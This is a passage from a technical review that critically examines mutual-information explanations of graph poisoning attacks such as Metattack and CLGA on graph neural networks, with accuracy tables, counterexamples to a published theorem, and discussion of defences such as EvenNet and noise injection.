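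Information can also fall without any loss of accuracy. In the two-clue example, the attack removes 0.09 bits, but the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time before and after. The attribute is the more reliable clue, so the best classifier follows it even when the two disagree, and the neighbour's class affects only how confident the classifier should be.

Finally, the derivation doesn't specify what to treat as random. If Cora were the only possible graph, its labels would have no uncertainty and every quantity in the derivation would be zero. We could instead treat Cora as a draw from a distribution over citation networks, in which case $Y$ is the whole list of 2,708 labels. Or we could draw a node at random and let $A$ stand for its surroundings, which gives information per node. The derivation works either way, but the values would differ. The distribution must also cover the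 attacker's behaviour, because $A'$ depends on the attributes, the clean edges and any labels the attacker used.

### Tracking the information during training

Ai and colleagues also tried to measure $I(A';Y|X)$. They consider a direct calculation infeasible, because it requires all possible values of $X$ and a dataset contains only some of them. In Cora, for example, the vocabulary has 1,433 words, so hardly any two papers are likely to have the same word vector. Simple counting would therefore make each vector appear to determine its paper's topic, and the graph structure would appear to add no information.

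Ai and colleagues instead used an approximation they call MIc. For both Cora and Citeseer, they trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on a graph altered by Metattack at a 20% perturbation rate, and computed MIc at every epoch (one round of training). MIc was much lower for the GCN trained on the altered graph, and it tracked accuracy. On the altered graphs, both fell sharply partway through training. Ai and colleagues take this as support for the lemma.

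The method for computing MIc is in an appendix. $I(A';Y|X)$ is a property of the graph and its labels, neither of which changes while a GCN trains, so it should be a flat line when plotted against the epoch. The plotted MIc curves rise and fall, so MIc must also depend on the GCN's weights.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Ai and colleagues trained GCNs on the altered graphs normally and with each of two training strategies they propose as defences. MIc fell under normal training but rose steadily under both strategies. The altered graph was the same each time, so the differences must come from the training.

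MIc therefore seems closer to an estimate of what the GCN has extracted from the structure so far. A model that extracts less will usually make more mistakes, so it is unsurprising that this estimate falls with accuracy. In terms of the split above, the measurement cannot distinguish a fall in $I(A';Y|X)$ from a rise in $\Delta$.

Ai and colleagues put the fall between epochs 10 and 50 in one passage and after epoch 50 in another, but in both accounts the GCN predicts better early in training than later, on the same graph. The amount of information in the graph is fixed, so it cannot explain the decline. The distribution shift that Li and colleagues describe could explain it, because the longer a GCN trains, the more closely it fits the corrupted neighbourhoods of the training nodes and the less its weights suit the test nodes.

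### Attacks on contrastive learning

An earlier account uses a different quantity, which involves no labels. *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Zhu, Ai and colleagues, 2023) studies GNNs trained by contrastive learning. Such a model makes two altered copies of the graph, usually by dropping random edges and hiding random attributes, and computes an embedding (a vector of numbers) for every node in each copy. Training makes the two embeddings of the same node similar and those of different nodes dissimilar. A simple classifier learns to predict labels from the embeddings only after this training.

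The usual training loss is infoNCE. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of node $i$ in the two copies, the loss for that node is

$$\ell(u_i,v_i) = -\log \frac{e^{\rho(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\rho(u_i,v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{\rho(u_i,v_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{\rho(u_i,u_k)/\tau}},$$

where $\rho$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs. The model averages this over all nodes and both directions.

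Zhu and colleagues considered two attacks. CLGA, designed for contrastive models, needs no labels and picks edges that raise the contrastive loss. Metattack was designed for GNNs that train on labels. They state in a theorem that both attacks work by minimising $I(G;Z)$, the mutual information between the graph $G = (X,A)$ and its embeddings $Z = f(G)$.

The proof for CLGA relies on the negative of the infoNCE loss being a lower bound on $I(G;Z)$. CLGA raises the loss, which lowers the bound, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mutual information falls too. This doesn't follow, because the bound can drop from 2 bits to 1 while the mutual information stays at 3.

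For Metattack, the proof uses the identity

$$I(G;Z) = H(G) - H(Y|Z) + H(Y|G,Z) - H(G|Y,Z).$$

Metattack raises the cross-entropy, which Zhu and colleagues connect to $H(Y|Z)$, so they infer that $I(G;Z)$ falls. This follows only if the other terms stay the same, including the entropy of the graph and the uncertainty about the graph that remains when the embeddings and labels are known. Both can change when an attacker changes edges. The theorem is therefore a plausible description of these attacks, but its proof doesn't establish it.

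Their experiments also show that the contrastive loss is only loosely related to the damage an attack does. The table gives the number of cross-class edges each attack added to Cora and the accuracy (%) of a classifier trained on embeddings from GRACE, a standard contrastive model. Accuracy on the clean graph was 81.0%.

| Perturbation rate | Cross-class edges added by CLGA | Accuracy under CLGA | Cross-class edges added by Metattack | Accuracy under Metattack |
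|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 232 | 79.0 | 248 | 72.5 |
| 10% | 465 | 76.8 | 486 | 65.4 |
| 15% | 690 | 75.4 | 705 | 52.6 |
| 20% | 912 | 73.1 | 914 | 41.2 |

CLGA raises the contrastive loss directly, yet at a 20% rate GRACE lost only eight points under it, compared with 40 under Metattack. The two attacks added almost the same number of cross-class edges, so the edge count cannot explain the difference either. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to Metattack targeting the test nodes. Metattack was given the split between training and test nodes, while CLGA had no labels.

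CLGA also damaged clustering, in which an algorithm groups the embeddings without using labels. Zhu and colleagues scored the groups by their normalised mutual information with the true classes. For GCA, the contrastive model that CLGA uses as its surrogate, this score on Cora fell by 22% at a 5% perturbation rate and by 41% at a 20% rate. Unlike $I(G;Z)$, the score measures information about the labels, but only the information that remains after grouping, so the embeddings may contain more.

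The quantity in the theorem is only indirectly related to the labels. If the model's weights are fixed, the graph completely determines the embeddings, so $I(G;Z)$ is simply the entropy of the embeddings. It measures how much they vary from one possible graph to another, whether or not that variation helps to predict a label. Because a contrastive model sees the labels only through the graph, the data processing inequality gives

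$$I(Z;Y) \le I(G;Z).$$

An attack that made $I(G;Z)$ small enough would therefore limit what any classifier could learn from the embeddings. But this limit is loose, because $I(G;Z)$ could fall a long way before the embeddings had to lose any information about the labels. The label of a Cora paper contains at most 2.8 bits, while Zhu and colleagues used embeddings of 32 numbers per node, which can hold far more.

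### Graph representation vulnerability

To compare models, Zhu and colleagues borrowed a measure from earlier work, graph representation vulnerability (GRV). It is the drop in $I(G;Z)$ between the clean graph $G$ and the attacked graph $G'$:

$$\text{GRV}(G,G') = I(G;f(G)) - I(G';f(G')).$$

A low value means the embeddings retain about as much information about the attacked graph as they did about the clean one. This version describes one attack. A worst-case version would replace the second term with its lowest value over all graphs an attacker could produce within the budget, and finding that value is as hard as finding the best attack.

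The three quantities differ in what they require:

| Quantity | What it measures | Depends on the model | Needs labels | Needs the clean graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I(A';Y\mid X)$ | What the structure adds about the labels beyond the attributes | No | Yes | Only to show a drop |
| $I(G;f(G))$ | How much of the graph the embeddings retain | Yes | No | Only to show a drop |
| GRV | The drop in that retained information under attack | Yes | No | Yes |

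A defender who has only the attacked graph cannot compute GRV, so Zhu and colleagues used it only to evaluate models after training. Their own defence, which learns which edges to drop, had a lower GRV than two other robust contrastive models under both CLGA and Metattack. The comparison favours their model to some extent, because they approximated the mutual information with the infoNCE loss, and their defence chooses which edges to drop partly by minimising that same loss.

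A low GRV also doesn't prove that a model is useful. A model that gave every node the same embedding on every graph would be useless for classification but perfectly robust by this measure. It would retain no information before or after an attack, so its GRV would be zero.

Even when the embeddings retain a lot of information about the attacked graph, some of it may concern the attacker's changes. The method in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) separates the two parts with the chain rule. If the embeddings $Z'$ depend on the clean graph only through the attacked one, then

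$$I(G';Z') = I(G;Z') + I(G';Z'|G).$$

The first term is information about the original graph, and the second is information about the attacker's changes. The method is designed to keep the first and discard the second, whereas GRV counts both as retained information. An embedding that recorded every false edge would lower GRV, even if those edges misled the classifier.

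## Is the information destroyed, or can the classifier no longer use it?

The mutual-information account implies that even if an attack removed everything the structure adds, an ideal classifier, which knows all the true probabilities, would do as well as a classifier that uses only the attributes. This is because $I(A';Y|X)$ is never negative, so the attributes and the attacked edges together contain at least as much information about the labels as the attributes alone. Experiments can test this.

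### Falling below the features-only baseline

Metattack can make a GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignores the graph. Zügner and Günnemann compared two GNNs on Citeseer with a logistic regression that used only the node attributes. Both GNNs were more accurate than the regression on the clean graph, but less accurate after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. In their main experiments, changing 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.4%, so the regression's accuracy was probably between these two figures.

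Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, give newer figures for a 20% budget. They used Metattack and the min-max version of projected gradient descent, and they added a third graph, ACM, a network of 3,025 research papers in three classes. EvenNet is their own model. The table gives mean accuracy over five splits, in per cent:

| Graph and attack | Features-only | GCN | EvenNet |
|---|---|---|---|
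| Cora, Metattack | 58.6 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Cora, min-max | 59.8 | 69.2 | 78.4 |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 62.9 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| Citeseer, min-max | 63.7 | 68.0 | 73.5 |
| ACM, Metattack | 85.7 | 68.3 | 89.8 |
| ACM, min-max | 85.7 | 69.4 | 89.8 |

On ACM, the GCN scored more than 16 points below the features-only classifier under both attacks. The one-point gap on Citeseer means little, because the features-only classifier's own score varied by about a point between attacks, even though it doesn't use the graph structure they change.

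The gap can be much larger for individual targets. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change as many edges at each target node as the node already had. On Citeseer, a features-only classifier then beat every GNN they tested, including those with defences. The best GNN classified 67.8% of the targets correctly, and a GAT only 8.9%.

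Lost information alone cannot explain these results. The GNNs must also be using their input poorly, as a GCN can on a heterophilic graph even without an attack.

On Cora, EvenNet was 14 points more accurate than the GCN under Metattack, though both were trained on the same kind of attacked graph. No model can extract more information about the labels than the graph contains, so much of the information the GCN failed to use must still have been in the graph. The GCN's accuracy alone doesn't show this. It stayed above the features-only level, so lost information could in principle account for its whole decline.

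### How much one edge tells about a label

A small example shows how information and accuracy can come apart. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each edge joins nodes of the same class with probability $h$. A node's label then has one bit of uncertainty, and learning a neighbour's label reduces it to $H(h)$, so one edge supplies

$$1 - H(h) = 1 + h\log_2 h + (1-h)\log_2(1-h) \text{ bits}.$$

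The next table starts from Cora's homophily, $h = 0.81$, and adds cross-class edges evenly over the graph. It compares a classifier that always copies a neighbour's class with one that is given $h$ and uses whichever works better, copying or reversing.

| Cross-class edges added | Homophily | Bits per edge | Accuracy of copying | Accuracy of the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.30 | 81% | 81% |
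| 20% | 0.675 | 0.09 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 62% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.03 | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| 200% | 0.27 | 0.16 | 27% | 73% |

The information falls to zero and then rises again, because an edge eventually becomes evidence that two nodes belong to different classes. A model that averages neighbours with fixed weights behaves like the copying rule and keeps getting worse, so the graph that harms it most is far from the least informative one.

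Attackers rarely have budgets large enough to reach this point, though. In the example, information and accuracy fall together up to 20%, and the loss of information is substantial. This is consistent with Ai and colleagues' lemma that an attack minimises $I(A';Y|X)$.

The share of information an attack removes also depends on the number of classes. Label informativeness, as Platonov and colleagues define it, is the bits per edge divided by the label's entropy. With two balanced classes the entropy is one bit, so the two measures are equal. With seven balanced classes and cross-class edges spread evenly among them, a homophily of 0.81 gives a label informativeness of 0.58, close to the 0.59 they measured for Cora. Adding 20% more edges, all cross-class, lowers it to 0.38, so the attack removes about a third of the information per edge, compared with 70% in the two-class example.

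These figures leave out the attributes, so none of them is $I(A;Y|X)$. Including attributes could even reverse the result. Attack edges tend to join nodes with little in common, and an ideal classifier might be able to recognise every added edge from the attributes at its two ends. If so, in the two-class example it would learn from each added edge that two labels differ, which is one bit of information. With 20% added edges, the average would be $(0.30 + 0.2 \times 1)/1.2 \approx 0.42$ bits per edge, more than in the clean graph. Real attack edges are harder to recognise, but the calculation shows that $I(A';Y|X)$ need not fall just because homophily does.

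GNNs can learn from cross-class edges that follow a pattern. Platonov and colleagues trained GNNs on versions of Cora and Citeseer to which other researchers had added cross-class edges in various patterns. The GCN's accuracy had a rank correlation with label informativeness of 0.72 on Cora and 0.76 on Citeseer, while its correlation with edge homophily was slightly negative on both. But no attacker chose these edges, and a real attacker has no reason to add edges in a pattern that helps the GNN.

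Platonov and colleagues also caution that label informativeness considers edges one at a time, so it can miss patterns in a whole neighbourhood. *ASEHybrid* (2026), which rewires graphs to make them easier to classify, treats label informativeness as a measure of how useful a neighbourhood could be. This can differ from how much a particular model gets out of the neighbourhood.

### Usable information

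Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of the information that a particular kind of model can extract. They illustrate the need for it with encrypted messages. If the encryption key is public, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text. The encrypted messages therefore carry the same mutual information about any label as the originals, even though they are nearly useless to a reader with realistic computing power.

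The definition starts with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that the observer may use. Each model $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big].$$

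Usable information is the reduction that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X).$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ widely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data that encode the labels in a highly nonlinear way may have high mutual information with them but little usable information.

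Computation can also increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, since processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Either way, the inequality does not limit how much usable information preprocessing can recover from an attacked graph.

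Usable information also has a conditional version, which measures what a second input adds:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A'\to Y|X) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X,A').$$

This can explain how a GCN falls below a features-only classifier. Xu and colleagues guarantee that usable information is never negative by requiring that the family be able to ignore its input. Many models can ignore an input by setting its weights to zero. A GCN has no such weights for its edges, because the attributes reach the output only after the model has averaged them over neighbours, so it can ignore the edges only by ignoring the attributes too. If $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$ is the best loss of the same network without edges, adding bad edges can raise the best achievable loss above it, which makes the usable information in the edges negative.

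The same comparison works for a single prediction. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that usable information for one case can be negative, which means the model would have done better ignoring the input. If a features-only classifier gives a node's correct class a probability of 0.7 and a GCN on the attacked graph gives it 0.2, the edges contribute $\log_2(0.2/0.7)$, or about −1.8 bits of usable information.

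Even usable information doesn't fully account for poisoning, because it is defined by the best model in the family, which training may not find. When Zügner and Günnemann attacked Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the clean graph lost very little accuracy on the attacked one. Most of the information was therefore still there in a form a GCN could use, but training on the attacked graph led to the wrong weights. The clean weights, though learned from the original graph, mostly relate words to topics and could hardly store its edges.

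Replacing mutual information with usable information would bring Ai and colleagues' lemma closer to what attackers do, because usable information is defined through the same cross-entropy loss that many attacks raise. Usable information would also fit MIc, their approximation of $I(A';Y|X)$, which changes during training even though the graph does not. But the revised lemma is close to a tautology, since it means roughly that an attack raises the lowest loss a GNN can reach. It becomes informative when it is used to predict that different kinds of model will perform differently on the same attacked graph.

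### Models built for heterophilic graphs

Models designed for heterophilic graphs are a natural test. If attacked edges still carry information, these models should lose less accuracy than a GCN.

A GCN performs poorly on cross-class edges partly because it applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours. Suppose a node has the value +1 and all $d$ of its neighbours have −1. The GCN's average is $(1-d)/(1+d)$, which is +1 with no neighbours, 0 with one and −0.5 with three. No single weight maps these three values to the same prediction. A model with separate weights for the node and its neighbours can subtract the neighbours' average from the node's own value, which gives 2 whenever the node has neighbours.

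Lei and colleagues tested whether such models stay accurate when the meaning of an edge changes. They generated homophilic and heterophilic graphs whose structure carried the same amount of information about two classes. One of the models, GPR-GNN, learns a weight for neighbours at each distance, and a negative weight lets it treat those neighbours as evidence that a node is not in their class. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on a strongly homophilic graph.

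| Model | Tested on a homophilic graph | Tested on a heterophilic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Features-only | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| GCN | 75.2 | 60.3 |
| GPR-GNN | 95.9 | 53.5 |
| EvenNet | 95.3 | 94.6 |

GPR-GNN fell below the features-only classifier even though the test graph was just as informative as before. When the training graph was also heterophilic, it reached 96.0%. So it can use either kind of structure, but it learns only the kind it trains on. Attacks create a milder mismatch of this kind between training and test nodes. After a 20% Metattack on Cora, Lei and colleagues measured a homophily of 0.42 in the training graph and 0.70 in the test graph.

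EvenNet avoids the problem by using only neighbours that are an even number of steps away. With two classes, a two-step walk ends in the class where it started with probability

$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(h-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

This is 0.69 at $h = 0.81$, falls to 0.5 at $h = 0.5$ and rises again to 0.61 at $h = 0.27$. It falls and rises with the information per edge because two steps across a class boundary lead back to the original class.

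Lei and colleagues saw this recovery in an evasion test that used DICE with budgets of 40% to 160% of the edges. The other models kept losing accuracy as the budget grew, but EvenNet became more accurate again at the highest budgets. If additions and removals are equally common, a 160% budget would remove almost all of Cora's same-class edges. This is good evidence that an attack can leave information that most GNNs cannot use, although no realistic attacker could make so many changes.

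At ordinary budgets, the results depend heavily on the model and on who ran the test. The next table shows percentage accuracy on Cora under Metattack at a 20% budget. All of these models except GAT can treat a node's own attributes separately from its neighbours' attributes.

| Model | Clean, Zhu and colleagues | Attacked, Zhu and colleagues | Attacked, Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.7 | 41.7 | 66.5 |
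| GPR-GNN | 81.8 | 48.3 | 76.3 |
| H2GCN | 83.9 | 57.8 | 71.6 |
| FAGCN | 81.6 | 60.1 | 72.1 |
| CPGNN | 80.7 | 74.6 | – |
| EvenNet | – | – | 77.7 |

In both studies, the models built for heterophily did better than GAT. But their results for GPR-GNN differ by 28 points, even though both used 10% of the nodes for training. Zhu and colleagues gave every model two layers of 64 units, which may have been a poor fit for some.

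The advantage also doesn't hold everywhere. On Citeseer, Zhu and colleagues found GPR-GNN only 35.3% accurate, compared with 48.4% for GAT. Under the min-max attack on Cora, Lei and colleagues found H2GCN and FAGCN less accurate than an ordinary GCN.

Where these models do help, they may just be relying more on node attributes. Zhu and colleagues favour this explanation because an attack on the edges leaves a node's own attributes intact. They prove that, for a simplified linear GNN on a homophilic graph, giving those attributes more weight reduces the harm from an attack. The extra weight would protect a model even if the attacked edges contained no information.

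CPGNN learns how strongly each class links to every other class and uses this to interpret a node's neighbours. It lost six points on Cora and seven on Citeseer, far less than the other heterophily models in the same study. Its ability to reinterpret edges may explain this, but so may its other differences from those models.

EvenNet provides stronger evidence that attacked edges remain useful. It too can rely on a node's own attributes, and may have mostly done so on ACM, where it was only four points more accurate than the features-only classifier. On Cora under Metattack, the features-only classifier reached 58.6% and EvenNet was 19 points better, a gap that attributes alone are unlikely to explain.

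Two-step neighbours may not fully explain EvenNet's success. After Metattack on Cora, the difference in homophily between the training and test graphs was 0.28 for direct neighbours and only 0.13 for two-step neighbours. After the min-max attack, the differences were 0.38 and 0.32, so looking two steps away removed little of the mismatch. Yet EvenNet was about as accurate under both attacks.

Ai and colleagues also found EvenNet robust on the small citation networks. With a 20% Metattack, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.2% on Cora and from 73.8% to 73.2% on Citeseer. On ogbn-arxiv, however, PRBCD with a budget of only 1% lowered EvenNet's accuracy from 63.2% to 36.4%, while a GCN still reached 54.8%. With a 10% budget, both models scored just over 29%.

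The choice of attack may explain this reversal. Metattack picks edges that harm a surrogate GCN, and those edges may leave information that EvenNet can use. Ai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim model, so PRBCD may have targeted EvenNet directly. They give no features-only result for this graph, so it is unclear whether either model did worse than one that uses only features.

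### Estimating information from a finite graph

Measuring $I(A';Y|X)$ directly would show how much information an attack destroys, but mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues explain that methods that make no assumptions about the distribution don't scale to such data. Methods that train a model to estimate a bound scale better but have other faults.

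One of these, contrastive predictive coding, uses the infoNCE loss, and its estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size. Even with all 2,708 Cora nodes in one batch, the limit would be about 11 bits. If the true values before and after an attack were both above this limit, the estimates could fail to show any drop. Another method has no such limit, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

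Usable information is easier to estimate, since it only requires training models from the chosen family and measuring their loss. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the error on a dataset $D$ is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_{|D|}(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal V}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{|D|}}.$$

The first term measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and $B$ limits the size of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities.

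The guarantee is weak for a graph like Cora. Suppose the model gives every class a probability of at least 1%, and we want 90% confidence. With 140 labelled nodes, the second term alone is about 2.7 bits, nearly the 2.8-bit maximum for a seven-way label. With 1,000 nodes, it is still about one bit. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The theorem also assumes that samples are drawn independently from one distribution. Nodes in a graph share neighbours, so they are not independent. A poisoning attack can also make the neighbourhoods of training nodes differ from those of test nodes, so an estimate from the training nodes may be badly wrong for the test nodes.

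## Does an attacked structure harm only the attributes it was built for?

Most attackers take the node attributes into account when they choose which edges to change, so the altered structure might do less harm to a model that uses different attributes. Ai and colleagues argue that it does less harm, and call this the pairwise effect.

Their theorem compares two inputs to a GNN $f$. Both contain the attacked structure $A'$, but one has the original attributes $X$ and the other has replacement attributes $X'$. The theorem consists of two inequalities. The structure inequality is

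$$I(A';Y|X) \le I(A';Y|X'),$$

which means that the attacked structure adds at least as much information about the labels to the replacement attributes as to the originals. The output inequality is

$$I(f(X,A');Y) \le I(f(X',A');Y),$$

which means that the GNN's output is at least as informative with the replacement attributes. The theorem places no restriction on $X'$. The version in *SFR-GNN*, which calls it the "paired effect", explicitly covers every $X'$ that has the same dimensions as $X$ and differs from it.

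### The proof

In *SFR-GNN*, Ai and colleagues prove the structure inequality using the information that three variables share:

$$I(A';Y;X) = I(A';Y) - I(A';Y|X).$$

This is the part of the structure's information about the labels that the attributes already provide. The proof goes as follows:

1. The attacker minimises $I(A';Y|X)$, which equals $I(A';Y) - I(A';Y;X)$.
2. The attacker can do this by lowering $I(A';Y)$ and raising $I(A';Y;X)$.
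3. Let $\tau$ be the upper bound of $I(A';Y;X)$. An ideal attacker reaches it, so $I(A';Y;X) = \tau$.
4. Replacing $X$ with $X'$ changes the conditional information by
$$I(A';Y|X') - I(A';Y|X) = \tau - I(A';Y;X').$$
5. This difference cannot be negative, because $I(A';Y;X')$ cannot exceed the upper bound $\tau$.

The last step of the proof is wrong. The proof introduces $\tau$ as the most that the attacker can achieve by changing edges while $X$ stays fixed. The last step needs $\tau$ to limit what any choice of $X'$ can achieve while $A'$ stays fixed, but the attacker's success against $X$ doesn't limit that.

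The shared information is largest when $X'$ is the label itself, where it equals $I(A';Y)$. So $\tau$ bounds the shared information for every $X'$ only if $\tau = I(A';Y)$, which means that $I(A';Y|X) = 0$. The proof therefore works only for an attacker who has removed all the label information that the structure adds to $X$. The structure inequality is then trivial because its left side is zero.

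The attacker's two aims in step 2 also conflict. Lowering $I(A';Y)$ lowers the maximum that the shared information can reach.

The proof doesn't cover the output inequality. For the well-trained GNN that Ai and colleagues assume, the chain rule gives

$$I(f(X,A');Y) = I(A';Y) + I(X;Y|A').$$

Changing the attributes leaves $I(A';Y)$ the same, so the output inequality holds exactly when $I(X;Y|A') \le I(X';Y|A')$. That is, given the attacked structure, the replacement attributes must carry at least as much information about the labels as the originals do. Attributes can meet this condition whether or not the attacker used those attributes.

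### Counterexamples

The counterexamples below follow directly from the definitions of mutual information and are not published results. They start from the earlier example, in which an attribute agrees with a two-class label 90% of the time and an attack has reduced the reliability of a neighbour's class to 60%. The table shows what happens when other attributes replace the original one. All information is in bits.

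| Attribute | What the attacked structure adds | What attribute and structure provide together |
|---|---|---|
| Original, right 90% of the time | 0.011 | 0.54 |
| The label itself | 0 | 1 |
| Original with noise, right 80% of the time | 0.019 | 0.30 |
| A constant | 0.029 | 0.03 |

If $X' = Y$, the structure can add nothing, so the structure inequality fails even though these are the best attributes a classifier could have. If $X'$ is constant, the structure inequality holds, but the output inequality fails because the classifier has lost everything the original attributes provided.

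*SFR-GNN* treats a higher $I(A';Y|X')$ as a sign that the attack is less harmful, but in this example it rises only because the attributes become less informative about $Y$, so the structure has more information to add.

Constant attributes can violate the structure inequality too. In the earlier example, the label records whether two coin flips match. If one flip is $X$ and the other is $A'$, the structure adds one bit of information about the label when combined with $X$, but none when combined with a constant $X'$.

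An ideal attacker with an unlimited budget would remove that bit. But suppose the label records whether $X$ matches the clean structure $A$, and the attacker can change only 10% of the flips in $A$. Changing a random 10% leaves 0.53 bits, and no other choice of 10% leaves less. This structure still adds nothing when $X'$ is constant, so the inequality fails even for the best attack within the budget. Real graphs can behave somewhat like this, since we learn little about a paper's topic from a citation unless we also know the cited paper's topic.

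Noise is the most important case, because Ai and colleagues use it in their experiment. Let $X' = X + N$, where the noise $N$ is independent of the attributes, structure and labels. Anyone who has $(X,A')$ can produce $(X',A')$ by adding noise, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I((X',A');Y) \le I((X,A');Y).$$

For a well-trained GNN, this reverses the output inequality. The two sides can at best be equal, which happens when the noise destroys none of the information that $X$ and $A'$ together provide about the labels.

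### What would save the theorem

The theorem holds if $X'$ meets two conditions:

$$I(A';Y;X') \le I(A';Y;X) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(X';Y|A') \ge I(X;Y|A').$$

The first condition is that the replacement attributes duplicate no more of the structure's information about the labels than the originals do. The second is that they provide at least as much information about the labels beyond what the structure provides. Under these conditions the theorem is true but adds almost nothing, because the conditions are the two inequalities rewritten.

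One useful consequence is that a defender who computes $X'$ from $X$ and $A'$ alone can never make the output of a well-trained GNN more informative. Improving it requires other information, such as the full text of the papers. When Ai and colleagues turn the pairwise effect into a defence, they add a condition on how much information $X'$ contains about the labels.

A different version of the pairwise effect needs no restriction on $X'$. Let $A'_X$ be the ideal attack against $X$, and $A'_{X'}$ the ideal attack against $X'$ with the same budget. By definition, no other attack leaves less information when the model uses $X$, so

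$$I(A'_X;Y|X) \le I(A'_{X'};Y|X).$$

The same holds for $A'_{X'}$ when the model uses $X'$. This comparison changes the attack while keeping the attributes fixed, whereas Ai and colleagues' theorem changes the attributes under a fixed attack. The difference matters because some attributes are better than others under any attack. The corrected version also doesn't establish how large the effect is, and it could be zero if one attack were ideal for both sets of attributes.

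### The noisy-attribute experiment

Ai and colleagues tested the pairwise effect by adding Gaussian noise to Cora's attributes, at noise ratios of 0.01 and 0.05. They then trained GCNs on graphs that Metattack had altered. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Perturbation rate | Original attributes | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
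| 10% | 72.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| 15% | 68.6 | 70.9 | 70.4 |
| 20% | 64.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 |

Noise raised accuracy at every attack budget, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Ai and colleagues give no standard deviations for this experiment. In their main results, the GCN's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.7 points at a 10% rate and 0.1 at 20%, so the gains are probably real if the accuracies in this experiment are also averages over ten runs. Likewise, the 0.6-point gain on the unattacked graph is probably real.

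Adding noise to the attributes recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the attack. At a 20% attack rate, accuracy fell by 18.8 points, and noise recovered 1.5 of them. Across the four attack budgets, noise recovered between 8% and 16% of the loss. Five times as much noise was no more effective, although it moved the attributes further from those the attacker had used.

The experiment also cannot support the theorem's explanation, because independent noise adds no information about the labels. If the noise ratio is a standard deviation and the word entries are 0 or 1, rounding would recover nearly every original entry, leaving every quantity in the theorem unchanged. The GCN must have made better use of the information it already had, but the theorem rules this out by assuming a well-trained GNN. In the previous section's terms, noise may have increased the usable information or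 helped training find better weights.

### Noise as regularisation

Noise often helps neural networks, even without an attack, by limiting overfitting. A network trained on slightly varying inputs cannot rely on their exact values, so it is less likely to fit accidental details of the training data. Limiting overfitting in this way is a form of regularisation, and it could be especially useful after a poisoning attack, which gives the model misleading neighbourhoods to fit.

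In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of GNN on seven unattacked graphs, adding random noise to the node attributes during training. The noise raised mean accuracy in all 21 combinations of GNN and graph. A GCN's accuracy increased from 87.3% to 88.1% on Cora and from 76.7% to 78.2% on Citeseer. Many of the gains are smaller than the standard deviations over five runs, but chance alone would rarely produce 21 gains out of 21. The gains are similar in size to those Ai and colleagues found at low attack budgets.

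Noise also helped after Yang and colleagues added random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, increasing the number of edges by up to 30%. These edges were not chosen to suit the attributes, so the noise had no pairing between edges and attributes to break.

Their analysis suggests why noise in the attributes might protect against changes in the edges. Ignoring normalisation, a GCN's first layer multiplies $A$, $X$ and a weight matrix $W$. A change $\Delta_A$ in the edges and a change $\Delta_X$ in the attributes both shift the result:

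$$(A+\Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW, \qquad A(X+\Delta_X)W = AXW + A\Delta_X W.$$

A model that has learned to tolerate one kind of shift may also tolerate the other. But the shifts from an attack are far from random, so this tolerance probably has limits.

NoisyGCN adds the noise inside the network. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to the values in its hidden layers. For a two-layer GCN, they derive the bound

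$$\gamma = \frac{2\big(\|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\|X\|\,\epsilon\big)^2}{\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ limits the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and altered graphs, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the structural change, and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. Doubling $\beta$ halves the bound. The bound depends on the attributes only through their overall size, $\|X\|$, so it is the same whether the attacker chose the edges for these attributes, for others or at random.

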